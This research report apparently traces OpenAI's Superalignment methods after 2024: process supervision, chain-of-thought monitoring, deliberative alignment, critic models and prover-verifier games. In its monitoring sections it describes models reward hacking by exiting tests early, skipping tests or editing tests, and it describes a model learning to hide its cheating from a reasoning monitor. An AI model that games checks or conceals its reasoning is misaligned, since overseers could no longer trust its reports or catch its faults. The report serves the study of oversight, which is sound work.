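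The result may also be less favourable in other fields. A model rarely gets a mathematics problem right by reasoning badly, so good reasoning and good results go together. Uesato and colleagues noted that elsewhere bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when an assistant raises its satisfaction ratings by manipulating users. A model that refrains from this will score lower, so the alignment tax could be positive in the situations where process supervision matters most for safety.

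The size of the alignment tax also depends on what process supervision is compared with. OpenAI had compared two reward models for ranking solutions, but it had not tested process supervision against the more serious competitor, reinforcement learning that simply rewards the generator for correct final answers. Leike said on AXRP two months after the announcement that it was "very unclear" whether step-by-step feedback would keep up with that approach in the long run. Ought had similarly warned in 2022 that it expected strong pressure to train whole systems on overall results, because doing so almost always improves whichever result the developer is measuring.

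Leike argued that even if the tax turned out to be positive, OpenAI could accept a less capable automated alignment researcher, because it would only have to be useful to OpenAI and wouldn't have to compete with other companies' products as a chatbot does. This is reasonable, but it gives up the commercial argument for process supervision. The method would then depend on OpenAI's commitment to the Superalignment plan, and therefore on the people who argued for that plan.

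The claim of a negative tax also omits the cost of labelling. Checking final answers cost almost nothing, but labelling the steps required people with advanced training to read about 100,000 solutions. Lightman told the forum that harder mathematics would require labellers with more expertise. His group was already exploring whether GPT-4 could do some of the labelling, but he described the results so far as inconclusive.

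Process supervision at OpenAI gets the grade "studied" for May 2024 because the company had published the paper and the data but had not reported using step labels to train a product.

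## Process supervision after 2024

In 2023 OpenAI claimed that feedback on each step of a model's reasoning would make models both more accurate and safer. The developers of reasoning models instead got most of their gains in accuracy by rewarding final answers, and OpenAI came to believe that rewarding or punishing the reasoning could make a model harder to supervise.

### Training on answers that a program can check

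When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it reported that o1's results kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, and that o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. OpenAI gave few details of how it rewarded the model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek was more open about its own reasoning models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it described an experimental model called R1-Zero, which learned to reason without any human examples. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question. A program rewarded solutions for having the right final answer and for following a set format, and the training algorithm compared each solution with the rest of its group:

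advantage = (solution's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If format is ignored and 4 of the 16 solutions are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write solutions like those with a positive advantage.

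R1-Zero was trained with pure outcome supervision, in which a program checked only the final answer and not the steps. A solution that cancelled the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 would earn the full reward. Over many problems, however, a bad method usually produces wrong answers, so training favours better methods. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its solutions also grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches without any labelled steps.

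R1-Zero's training run was too large for humans to label the steps of every solution. The model trained on 512 solutions at a time for 10,400 rounds, or about 5.3 million solutions in all. OpenAI's human labellers had covered 75,000 solutions for its 2023 dataset, about a seventieth as many. A model's solutions also change as it improves, so labels on its early mistakes become less useful.

### Why DeepSeek avoided process reward models

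A process reward model could have scored all those solutions without people. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company avoided using one because it had seen models exploit learned reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning, known as reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to counter this would have taken more compute and complicated training.

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and reported that they were unsuccessful. It had trouble defining a step outside well-structured subjects, and judging whether a given step was correct. Automatic labels were unreliable, and human labels were too expensive at scale. DeepSeek still considered the models good at ranking finished solutions, the use OpenAI had tested in 2023, but found that their benefit in its training experiments did not justify the extra compute.

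This is useful evidence from a company unaffected by the departures from OpenAI, but it is limited. DeepSeek gave few details of the failed experiments and cautioned that they did not prove the approach unworkable. It also rejected learned reward models that judge only the final answer, so its objection was to using any learned judge where a simple program would do. That objection applies to process supervision only because no simple program can check an ordinary reasoning step.

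DeepSeek did put some pressure on the reasoning of R1, its general-use model. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought, so DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the right language. The reasoning became easier to read, but performance fell slightly. This was an ordinary, positive alignment tax, whereas OpenAI had reported a negative one.

In the last part of training, one reward model scored R1's answers for helpfulness and another scored them for safety. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible. The safety model also scored the reasoning and could penalize harmful content in it. OpenAI had by then ruled out this practice for its own models.

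### Where step scoring still helps

Step scoring works best after a model has finished training, when it helps to choose among solutions or guide a search. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes process reward models as effective for this purpose but says that reward hacking has limited their use in reinforcement learning. It attributes much of the hacking to the usual practice of adding up the scores of future steps.

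A model trained on the total of its step scores can get a higher reward by writing extra steps that score well. For example, a solution with a serious mistake whose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 totals 2.8, while a sound solution with two steps that each score 0.95 totals only 1.9. Cheng and colleagues propose using the lowest step score instead, which gives 0.1 and 0.95. Lightman and colleagues tried the same rule in 2023 when they ranked GPT-4's solutions, and it made little difference. The choice of rule matters more in training, because the model can adapt to it.

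Training on final answers is also limited because it needs an answer key. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), which proposes a new kind of process reward model, makes this point and adds that most existing ones judge each step in isolation. The need for an answer key keeps step scoring attractive for work that no program can check. The Superalignment team cared most about such work, but it is also where developers would find it hardest to notice a model gaming the scores.

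OpenAI may have used step scores with o1. When o1 made 1,000 attempts at each AIME problem and a "learned scoring function" ranked them, its score rose to 93%. A similar function helped a version of o1 choose which programs to submit to the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. That version scored 213 points using this and other selection methods, compared with 156 when submissions were chosen at random. OpenAI did not disclose whether the function scored individual steps or whole solutions, so it is unclear whether it was developed directly from the 2023 process reward model.

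### The rule of September 2024

In the o1 announcement, OpenAI also said it could not "train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought." It wanted to read the model's reasoning for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user, and it reasoned that this would work only if the model was free to write down its thoughts unaltered.

This was close to the opposite of what OpenAI had argued in May 2023, when it wanted to reward reasoning that people approved of. It now wanted to leave the reasoning alone so that people could find things they did not approve of.

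The rule was also convenient for OpenAI, which hid the raw chain of thought from users, partly for competitive advantage, and showed them a model-written summary. Text that users never see does not have to be polite or follow a content policy. OpenAI therefore gave up little in 2024 by leaving the reasoning untrained, so the rule is weaker evidence than it might seem that the company would make sacrifices for safety.

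### A monitor that reads the reasoning

OpenAI published its main evidence for the rule in March 2025. The study's lead author, Bowen Baker, had contributed to the 2023 work on process supervision and stayed when others left. Leo Gao, who co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, also took part.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues watched one of OpenAI's most advanced models during training. The model had to write or repair code until it passed a set of automatic tests. It learned two ways to cheat that worked in nearly every exercise. One made the program exit before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that caused the tests to be skipped.

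The researchers asked GPT-4o to look for cheating by a more capable model. One version of this monitor saw only that model's actions and final output, and another also read its chain of thought. Both tricks left recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could afterwards find the cases each monitor had missed with a simple search.

| Measure | Actions and output only | With the chain of thought |
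|---|---|---|
| Early exits caught | 40% | 93% |
| Skipped tests caught | 80% | 97% |
| Both tricks together | 60% | 95% |
| Share of alarms that matched either trick | 81% | 77% |

The last row understates the accuracy of both monitors, because they checked for any kind of cheating and the text search recognised only two kinds. The monitor that read the reasoning also flagged rarer tricks, such as decompiling a leftover file that contained the solution. In one case the model wrote that a proper fix would be hard and that it could "fudge" the result. OpenAI used the alarms to find and repair faults in its training exercises.

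The 95% figure applies only to two crude tricks that the researchers already knew about. Nobody knows how much cheating both monitors missed. Still, a weaker model successfully supervised a stronger one in a real training run, and how to do that was the Superalignment team's central problem.

### Penalising bad thoughts

Baker and colleagues also tried punishing a less advanced model for planning to cheat. The model did exercises where it could easily cheat by editing the tests, and it earned its reward only if it passed the tests without setting off a monitor that read only its chain of thought. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed the tests but failed once they had undone the model's changes to them.

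The incentives were simple enough to set out in a table, with 1 for a reward and 0 for none:

| What the model does | What it writes beforehand | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the code | A plan for the fix | 1 | 1 |
| Edits the tests | A plan to edit the tests | 1 | 0 |
| Edits the tests | Nothing suspicious | 1 | 1 |

The penalty removes the reward only for cheating openly, so the model learned both to cheat less and to hide its cheating. Throughout training, it produced more honest solutions than a model trained without the penalty. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In one example, the model reasoned through several plausible ideas about the fault in the code, then replaced the test with a line that did nothing.

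Early in training, the model solved more problems under the penalty and cheated no more than before. The researchers could tell when this stopped being true only because they had built exercises in which they could detect cheating by other means. In ordinary training, a developer would see the alarms gradually stop and might conclude that the model had stopped cheating.

They also tested the monitor as a filter. The model could make up to 32 attempts at a problem, and the researchers took the first one the monitor accepted. If the model had trained against the monitor, cheating solutions got past the filter increasingly often from about a quarter of the way through training. For the model that had not trained against it, accepted cheating stayed rare, but by the middle of training the monitor often rejected all its attempts. This second kind of failure is preferable in a safety measure because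 the developer can see it.

The experiment was deliberately designed to make concealment easy. The monitor could not see the model's actions, and editing a test takes little thought. A more complicated deception might require more planning in the chain of thought, which would make it harder to hide. Even so, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) advised all developers of advanced reasoning models not to apply strong supervision directly to the chain of thought. The company was prepared to give up some performance to keep the reasoning readable, a sacrifice that Baker and colleagues called a "monitorability tax".

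### Correct steps and bad intentions

Baker and colleagues described their penalty as a form of process supervision and wrote that their results complicated the traditional view of its safety benefits. This is a fair criticism of the broad claim OpenAI made in 2023. But Lightman and colleagues had scored steps for correctness, whereas Baker and colleagues penalised signs of bad intent in their 2025 experiment, so their results are not necessarily evidence against Lightman's method.

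A mathematical step can be judged right or wrong as written. If a model stops cancelling the 6s in 16/64 and divides properly instead, its solution has improved. A written intention to cheat, however, only warns of a harmful later action, and training can remove the warning without preventing the action. Baker and colleagues did not test whether scoring steps for correctness would have the same effect.

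Process supervision might still do some damage. Rewarding a model for steps that look valid could train it to write what its grader favours, including a tidy argument for an answer it reached some other way. Developers of process reward models have already seen models game the scores, but that evidence concerns accuracy and does not show that the models were hiding misbehaviour.

The distinction was still unsettled in July 2025, when researchers from several laboratories and institutes published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They used "process supervision" for any direct shaping of a model's reasoning, including rewards for brevity, valid steps or inoffensive language. They warned that it might make the reasoning a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. They also thought it plausible, though far from clear, that some forms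 could substantially improve alignment, and that a firm commitment to leave the reasoning alone could rule out useful safety methods. If process supervision greatly improved alignment and reduced monitorability only slightly, they wrote, a developer might reasonably choose it.

Later research gives some support to this caution about a blanket ban. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained models to make their reasoning more informative about their output. Their objective uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

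information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning

If a model is equally likely to cheat or not, there is one bit of uncertainty about its choice. Reasoning that always reveals the choice removes that bit, while reasoning that looks the same either way removes none of it. Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and it restored most or all of the lost monitorability. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour by models that had not lost monitorability. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) takes a similar approach with three open models. One version of its approach uses reinforcement learning with another AI as the judge.

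Baker's penalty took away a model's reward when it admitted to cheating, whereas Anwar's objective rewards reasoning that reveals the model's upcoming action. Some pressure on the chain of thought can therefore improve supervision. OpenAI's 2025 advice allowed for this by describing the restriction as one to keep until researchers understood the effects better.

### Evidence or departures?

OpenAI announced its rule in September 2024, six months before it published the results of the 2025 experiment, in which Baker's team monitored a model more advanced than o1. This order suggests that the experiment did not simply change OpenAI's mind. The rule initially rested mainly on an argument, and Uesato and colleagues had raised similar doubts about written reasoning in 2022. The experiment gave OpenAI a reason to keep the rule and to urge others to adopt it.

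The departures explain the change even less, although the rule appeared four months after Leike and Sutskever, who had backed process supervision, resigned. Sutskever and Schulman, two of the people behind the 2023 work and by then at new companies, both formally endorsed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which named process supervision as a possible threat to monitorability. Endorsing a paper does not mean agreeing with every sentence, but they would probably not have fought the change if they had stayed.

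Other laboratories also worked on monitoring models' reasoning. Baker, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic were the joint paper's senior authors. Shah's colleagues at Google DeepMind, which had no comparable departures, later developed their own measure of monitorability. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had an AI rate whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored well on both.

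The arrival of reasoning models is the most likely cause. GPT-4's worked solutions in 2023 were a kind of answer, written for a reader, so it made sense to correct them. A reasoning model uses its chain of thought as working memory. Korbak and colleagues point out that in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text. A model that needs the text to solve a hard problem therefore cannot easily leave out all its important reasoning. This made the text more useful for supervisors to read, so they had more to lose by distorting it.

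The new policy also had advocates at OpenAI. Baker stayed to study it, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, co-wrote the March 2025 paper and still supported chain-of-thought monitoring in September 2026. It is unclear whether the policy would survive if they left.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

A ban on grading the chain of thought protects it only from direct pressure. Developers still train the model on its final answers, and that training can also change its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* demonstrates two ways this can happen even if the grader never sees the reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may also start to write safe-looking reasoning. And because each word depends on the words before it, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces that reasoning too. The paper also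 describes ways to reduce both effects.

OpenAI introduced 13 tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) to measure whether its own training was doing this kind of damage. Some add a hint to a question and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the model used it. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can identify the one the model followed. The rest ask the monitor to predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated.

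In almost every test, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that read only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. These were only two runs, and OpenAI acknowledged that much larger ones might give a different result. Monitors scored very low on one test, which measured whether they could spot reasoning about pleasing the user.

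The tests also gave a rough estimate of the monitorability tax. A small model that thinks for longer can nearly match a larger model that thinks briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor. But it needs more compute for each answer and may take longer to respond. OpenAI said it might need to accept this tax as its models took on riskier work, but did not commit to doing so.

In April 2026 OpenAI released part of the test suite for others to use, with example results from the model GPT-5.4 Thinking. A month later, it disclosed that it had broken its own rule in training that model.

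### Grading the reasoning by accident

OpenAI built a system to detect when the AI graders that score a model's work had mistakenly been given access to its chain of thought. It ran the system on past training and found that this had happened in some of its reinforcement learning, including for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader had scored 1.5% of the trajectories, which are complete attempts at a task, including the reasoning.

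OpenAI gave an early draft of its findings to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and revised it in response to criticism. The group's assessment is in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had looked for damage in several ways:

- It compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measured difference in the rewards they gave.
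- It checked the models' monitorability scores, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.
- It retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found that its monitorability score was unaffected. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It ran separate experiments on how much grading it takes to distort a chain of thought. All but one of them exposed more samples to grading than the training of any released model had, and none changed the properties that OpenAI measured.

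OpenAI concluded that the accident had probably done little harm. Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the tests removed about 80% of its concern. It was still worried about rare events. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and the grader marked it down each time, the model could learn to stop mentioning that wish without any change in its average monitorability score.

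The review puts the share of all trajectories in this example at 1.5 in 10,000, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000. The smaller share is less worrying, but it still matters because the training runs are so large. Redwood Research guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), in which case the penalised trajectories would contain about 150 million. The reviewer tentatively gave a 3% probability that the accident had taught the models to keep quiet about something of this sort.

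Readers' confidence in the reassuring conclusion depends partly on how much they trust OpenAI. Redwood Research found the case reasonable if it gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but "absolutely not convincing" if it assumed that the company had reported selectively. OpenAI had kept secret, for commercial reasons, how much compute the training used, and outsiders need that figure to judge how much pressure the graders applied.

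Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, near the end of its training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this.

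The 8% and 1.5% figures measure how often a grader had access to the reasoning, so they do not show that Anthropic's models were harmed five times as much. A grader might not use the reasoning, or a few penalties might have a large effect. Redwood Research also noted that Anthropic relied little on chain-of-thought monitoring when arguing that its models were safe, and so had less reason to prioritize the rule.

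In that earlier post, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought free of such training. Some of OpenAI's staff cared about the rule, but the company still broke it through its graders. A company can have many groups building training exercises, and any of them can pass the reasoning to a grader by mistake. Redwood Research estimated that one person at Anthropic could have built a fairly reliable check in a couple of weeks. OpenAI's automatic detector protects the policy from future staff changes better than another memo would, provided someone keeps it running and acts on the results.

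### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI still shaped its models' reasoning in some ways. In December 2024, three months after it announced the rule, it described a training method that teaches a model to think about safety policies before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) calls this a combination of process and outcome supervision, which makes it the closest successor to the 2023 idea among the methods OpenAI has used in its products. Manas Joglekar, one of the weak-to-strong authors, co-wrote the paper.

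The training has four stages:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives a model the relevant safety policy along with each of a set of prompts, and collects the reasoning and answers that result. A reward model that also has the policy filters out the poor ones.
3. It removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so that the model learns to recall the policy and reason about it unaided.
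4. It uses reinforcement learning, with a reward model that has the policy, to improve the way the model uses its reasoning.

In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded message asking for an untraceable way to pay for something, so that the police cannot find him. The model decodes the message in its chain of thought, recognises an attempt to get around its rules, recalls the policy on helping with crime and refuses.

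The approach seems to have worked well. On a set of difficult prompts, including attempts to bypass safeguards, o1-preview gave safe answers 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's o1 announcement. Some of the difference may come from o1-preview's greater general ability rather than its safety training. Researchers were still studying the method in April 2026, in work such as *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*.

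Deliberative alignment is hard to reconcile with the rule against training policy compliance onto the chain of thought, because its third stage trains the model to write reasoning that cites policy. The best defence is that imitation puts less pressure on the reasoning than a penalty does. The model copies a fixed set of examples, whereas a model under Baker's penalty could keep varying its reasoning until the monitor missed something. But examples can also teach a model to make its reasoning look proper. Baker and colleagues said it was unclear how this kind of fine-tuning affects monitorability, and that reinforcement learning could later strengthen any bad habits it introduced.

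### Grades for the two claims

This report does not rate OpenAI's use of process supervision, which scores reasoning steps for accuracy, as of late 2026. The learned scoring function used with o1 might have been a process reward model, but that possibility is not enough to rate the technique "used". OpenAI also treated any grader access to the chain of thought as a fault, regardless of what the grader was looking for. That rule may also have made the technique harder to revive, because a process reward model would need such access during reinforcement learning. Outside OpenAI, the technique is rated "studied", with better results in choosing among finished solutions than in training.

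OpenAI has reversed its position on the alignment claim. It had proposed rewarding reasoning that people approve of, but now has a policy against doing so in reinforcement learning, which it has backed with an experiment and an automatic detector. It uses deliberative alignment, which shapes the reasoning mainly by example, and chain-of-thought monitoring, which serves the original aim of letting people check how a model reached its answer.

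## Critic models and other Superalignment work that continued at OpenAI

By late 2025 an AI model was reviewing every change OpenAI's engineers proposed to the company's code. Maja Trębacz, who helped build it, had also worked on CriticGPT, the Superalignment team's critic model. Her staying might explain why the method lasted, but OpenAI also had an obvious commercial use for it. The team's work on prover-verifier games and sparse autoencoders had no such obvious use, which makes it a helpful comparison.

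### Training a critic on sabotaged code

CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 that took a question and a model's answer, usually a short Python program, and wrote comments on the answer's errors. Such a model is hard to train because someone has to judge its comments. If the critic flags a program for misusing an obscure library, a rater who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the comment is right, or what else the critic has missed.

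McAleese and colleagues got around this by paying contractors to break the code first:

1. A contractor took a program that ChatGPT had written and added a subtle bug.
2. The contractor described the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's work.
3. They tested the bug on an existing critic, which was supposed to miss it at least once in three attempts. If it didn't, the contractor looked for a harder bug.
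4. The contractor then compared several critiques of the broken program. They rated whether each one mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems and whether it made any up.
5. The researchers used the overall ratings to train a reward model and then the critic, as in ordinary training on human feedback.

In one example, a function was supposed to return several separate empty lists. The contractor inserted a bug that is easy to miss at a glance. The function now returned the same list several times, so adding an item to one list would add it to all of them.

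A planted bug gave raters something definite to check, and they agreed with each other more often when the code contained one. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

### How the critiques compared with people's

The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters who did not know where the critiques came from preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on mistakes ChatGPT had made itself.

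The 63% figure is the better guide to real use because it comes from natural mistakes, and CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs. It is still not ideal, since a person had already noticed those mistakes. McAleese and colleagues also thought better human reviewers surely existed. The contractors wrote shorter reviews than the models and sometimes didn't know the library in question.

CriticGPT was also somewhat useful outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters found problems that serious in only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison slightly overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because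 the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

On a harder test, the critiques did not significantly help contractors, who had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult competition problem worked, without running either. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the test put the critic at a disadvantage, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to find a working solution while the critic had little compute to examine it. This worrying result matters more for the Superalignment plan than the encouraging 63%.

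### Finding bugs and inventing them

A critic that makes more comments catches more real bugs, but it also reports more bugs that do not exist. CriticGPT invented problems less often than ChatGPT did, but much more often than people did.

Trębacz proposed a way to adjust this balance. The program generated 28 critiques of different lengths for each answer and chose the one with the highest total:

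total = reward model's score + m × number of problems raised

Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.5, and one with five comments scores 0.9. If m, the amount added for each comment, is 0.1, the totals are 1.7 and 1.4, so the shorter critique ranks higher. If m is 0.3, the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, and the longer one ranks higher. OpenAI could therefore change how cautious the critic was by adjusting m, without retraining it.

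McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant collecting a separate set of training data for each one, which cost too much. They also had to assume that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. People paired with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and invented fewer. The people contributed mainly by deleting bad comments.

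When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it said it was starting to bring similar models into the work of the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. It has published no known account of how that went. The grade for May 2024 is "studied".

### From CriticGPT to a code reviewer

Eighteen months later, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) described a reviewer that OpenAI had trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. According to the paper, CriticGPT had shaped the team's methods but had been designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment.

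CriticGPT read one short piece of code, and most later review tools read only the lines a programmer had changed. The biggest difference is that the new reviewer can search all the files in a project's repository, so it can detect when an edit that looks correct breaks something elsewhere. It can also run the code to check for a suspected problem. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and special training for code review improved it further.

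The other change was in how much to report. OpenAI decided to miss some bugs in return for comments that developers would trust, because people soon stop reading a tool that keeps bothering them over nothing. Trębacz and colleagues set out when a comment is worth making:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a possible bug would waste 600 minutes if it got through, checking the comment takes 30 minutes, and a false alarm loses trust worth 60 minutes. Even if the reviewer has only a 30% chance of being right, the comment is worth 180 − 30 − 42 = 108 minutes. A comment about a typo might be 95% likely to be right but save only 2 minutes and take 3 to check. Its value is 1.9 − 3 − 3, or about −4 minutes, so the reviewer should not make it. These figures are invented, but they show why accuracy alone is a poor guide to which comments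 to make.

The quality of the comments is hard to measure. Trębacz (2025), in a talk with the same title, said that even very experienced engineers struggled to judge comments on code they weren't responsible for. Several times she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and learned that it was right only after investigating for an hour. OpenAI therefore tried the reviewer on her team, then across the company and then with outside users, and watched what developers did with it.

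By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day, as well as all of OpenAI's own. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of their reactions to comments were positive. Trębacz and colleagues also reported that the reviewer had stopped problems that would have blocked product launches.

The 52.7% doesn't measure how many comments were correct, since a developer can ignore a good comment, or accept a bad one because Codex offers to make the change. It also leaves out bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues wrote that fewer changes now needed fixing afterwards, but gave no figure. They also worried that teams would treat a clean review as a guarantee.

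### When the reviewer is also the author

The same underlying model writes and reviews code for Codex. This is convenient because the reviewer improves whenever the coder does, but the two may share blind spots. A model trying to get bad code past the reviewer would also be unusually well placed to do so.

To check whether its AI reviewer was worse at judging code from its own model, OpenAI compared reviews of code written by people with reviews of code written entirely by Codex. Developers acted on 53% of the comments on human code and 46% of those on Codex's. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on both. That is plausible, since people may care less about polishing code they didn't write, but the figures can't rule out that the reviewer is worse at judging Codex's code.

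Another test is slightly more concerning. When the researchers gave the reviewer less compute, its ability to find bugs fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. The test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it could not reveal flaws that both the reviewer and the developers had missed.

OpenAI keeps the automatic checks that score code during training separate from the reviewer that developers use, and it allows those checks to be oversensitive. Trębacz and colleagues warned that if one checker did both jobs, a model might learn to write code that satisfies it, making later reviews less reliable. OpenAI also asked for this kind of independence in its 2026 job advertisement for an oversight researcher.

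### Did the author or the product keep it alive?

OpenAI's grade for critic models is "used", because it relies on one to check its own code. No known policy requires it to.

Trębacz worked on CriticGPT's balance between catching real bugs and reporting ones that don't exist, which became the central design problem of the code reviewer. But she is the only one of CriticGPT's six authors among the six people named on the 2025 post, which they wrote with the rest of the Codex team.

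The commercial explanation is stronger. Coding agents were producing more code than people could read, and OpenAI was selling one of them. GitHub and several startups were also selling AI code review by 2025, so OpenAI would probably have built a reviewer whoever was on its staff. The team had intended CriticGPT to help raters produce better training data for future models, and it had shown promise on answers without code. But the version known to be in daily use helps programmers, which fits the commercial explanation because they had an immediate reason to want it.

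Trębacz's presence may have had more effect on the kind of reviewer OpenAI built than on whether it built one. A product team could have made a useful bug finder without her, but might not have checked whether it was weaker on AI-written code or published the results as safety research. The author counts from 2024 suggested that critic models would fade least at OpenAI. They have faded least so far, but someone could have predicted the same from their use in a product.

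### Prover-verifier games

Another part of the Superalignment team developed prover-verifier games, which, like critic models, were meant to make a strong model's work easier to check. The games train the model that does the work to write it in a way that makes flaws easier to find, whereas a critic system uses a second model to find them.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. It got better at the problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these as judging solutions from before the training, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

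The researchers adapted a game that Cem Anil and others had proposed in 2021. It has a large model, the prover, and a verifier trained with about a thousandth as much compute. Each round goes as follows:

1. The verifier trains on a mix of correct and incorrect solutions and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover gets a new problem and an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover should solve the problem convincingly. A sneaky one should write a convincing solution with the wrong answer.
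3. Reinforcement learning improves the prover in both roles.
4. The prover's new solutions, including the ones that fooled the verifier, go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

The reward depends on how far the verifier's score is above the average for that problem. If a solution is 0.8 above average, the rewards are:

| Role | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +0.8 | −0.8 |
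| Sneaky | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Any solution that scores below average gets −1, whatever the role, so an unconvincing solution never pays.

The sneaky prover's tricks became subtler as the verifier improved. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third, its arithmetic was correct, but it had made Shawna five times Aliya's age, which gave an answer of 75. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training critics on such solutions, which could replace some of the errors that contractors inserted by hand for CriticGPT.

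After several rounds, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could before the training, and the prover solved more problems. But it improved only about half as much as it did when rewarded for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a "legibility tax" and thought a better design might reduce it.

Most surprisingly, solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check. The evidence comes from only one set of fairly easy problems, and the game needs correct answers to train on. The researchers also tested the sneaky solutions on people in a pilot study that they described as flawed.

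Verifier size also mattered. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from one round to the next, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes. This result is tentative because Kirchner and colleagues had not tuned the settings for every size. It still suggests a reason to watch OpenAI's later code reviewer closely, because the same model writes and checks the code, although OpenAI does not train Codex to deceive the reviewer.

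### Was it the "universal verifier" in GPT-5?

Kirchner was still at OpenAI when the research came out on 17 July 2024. He told reporters that the team was very excited about where to take it next, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI used a game to help AI models explain themselves better*. Leike, Harri Edwards and Yuri Burda had left before publication, and Kirchner had left by the end of August, so OpenAI had lost four of the paper's six authors.

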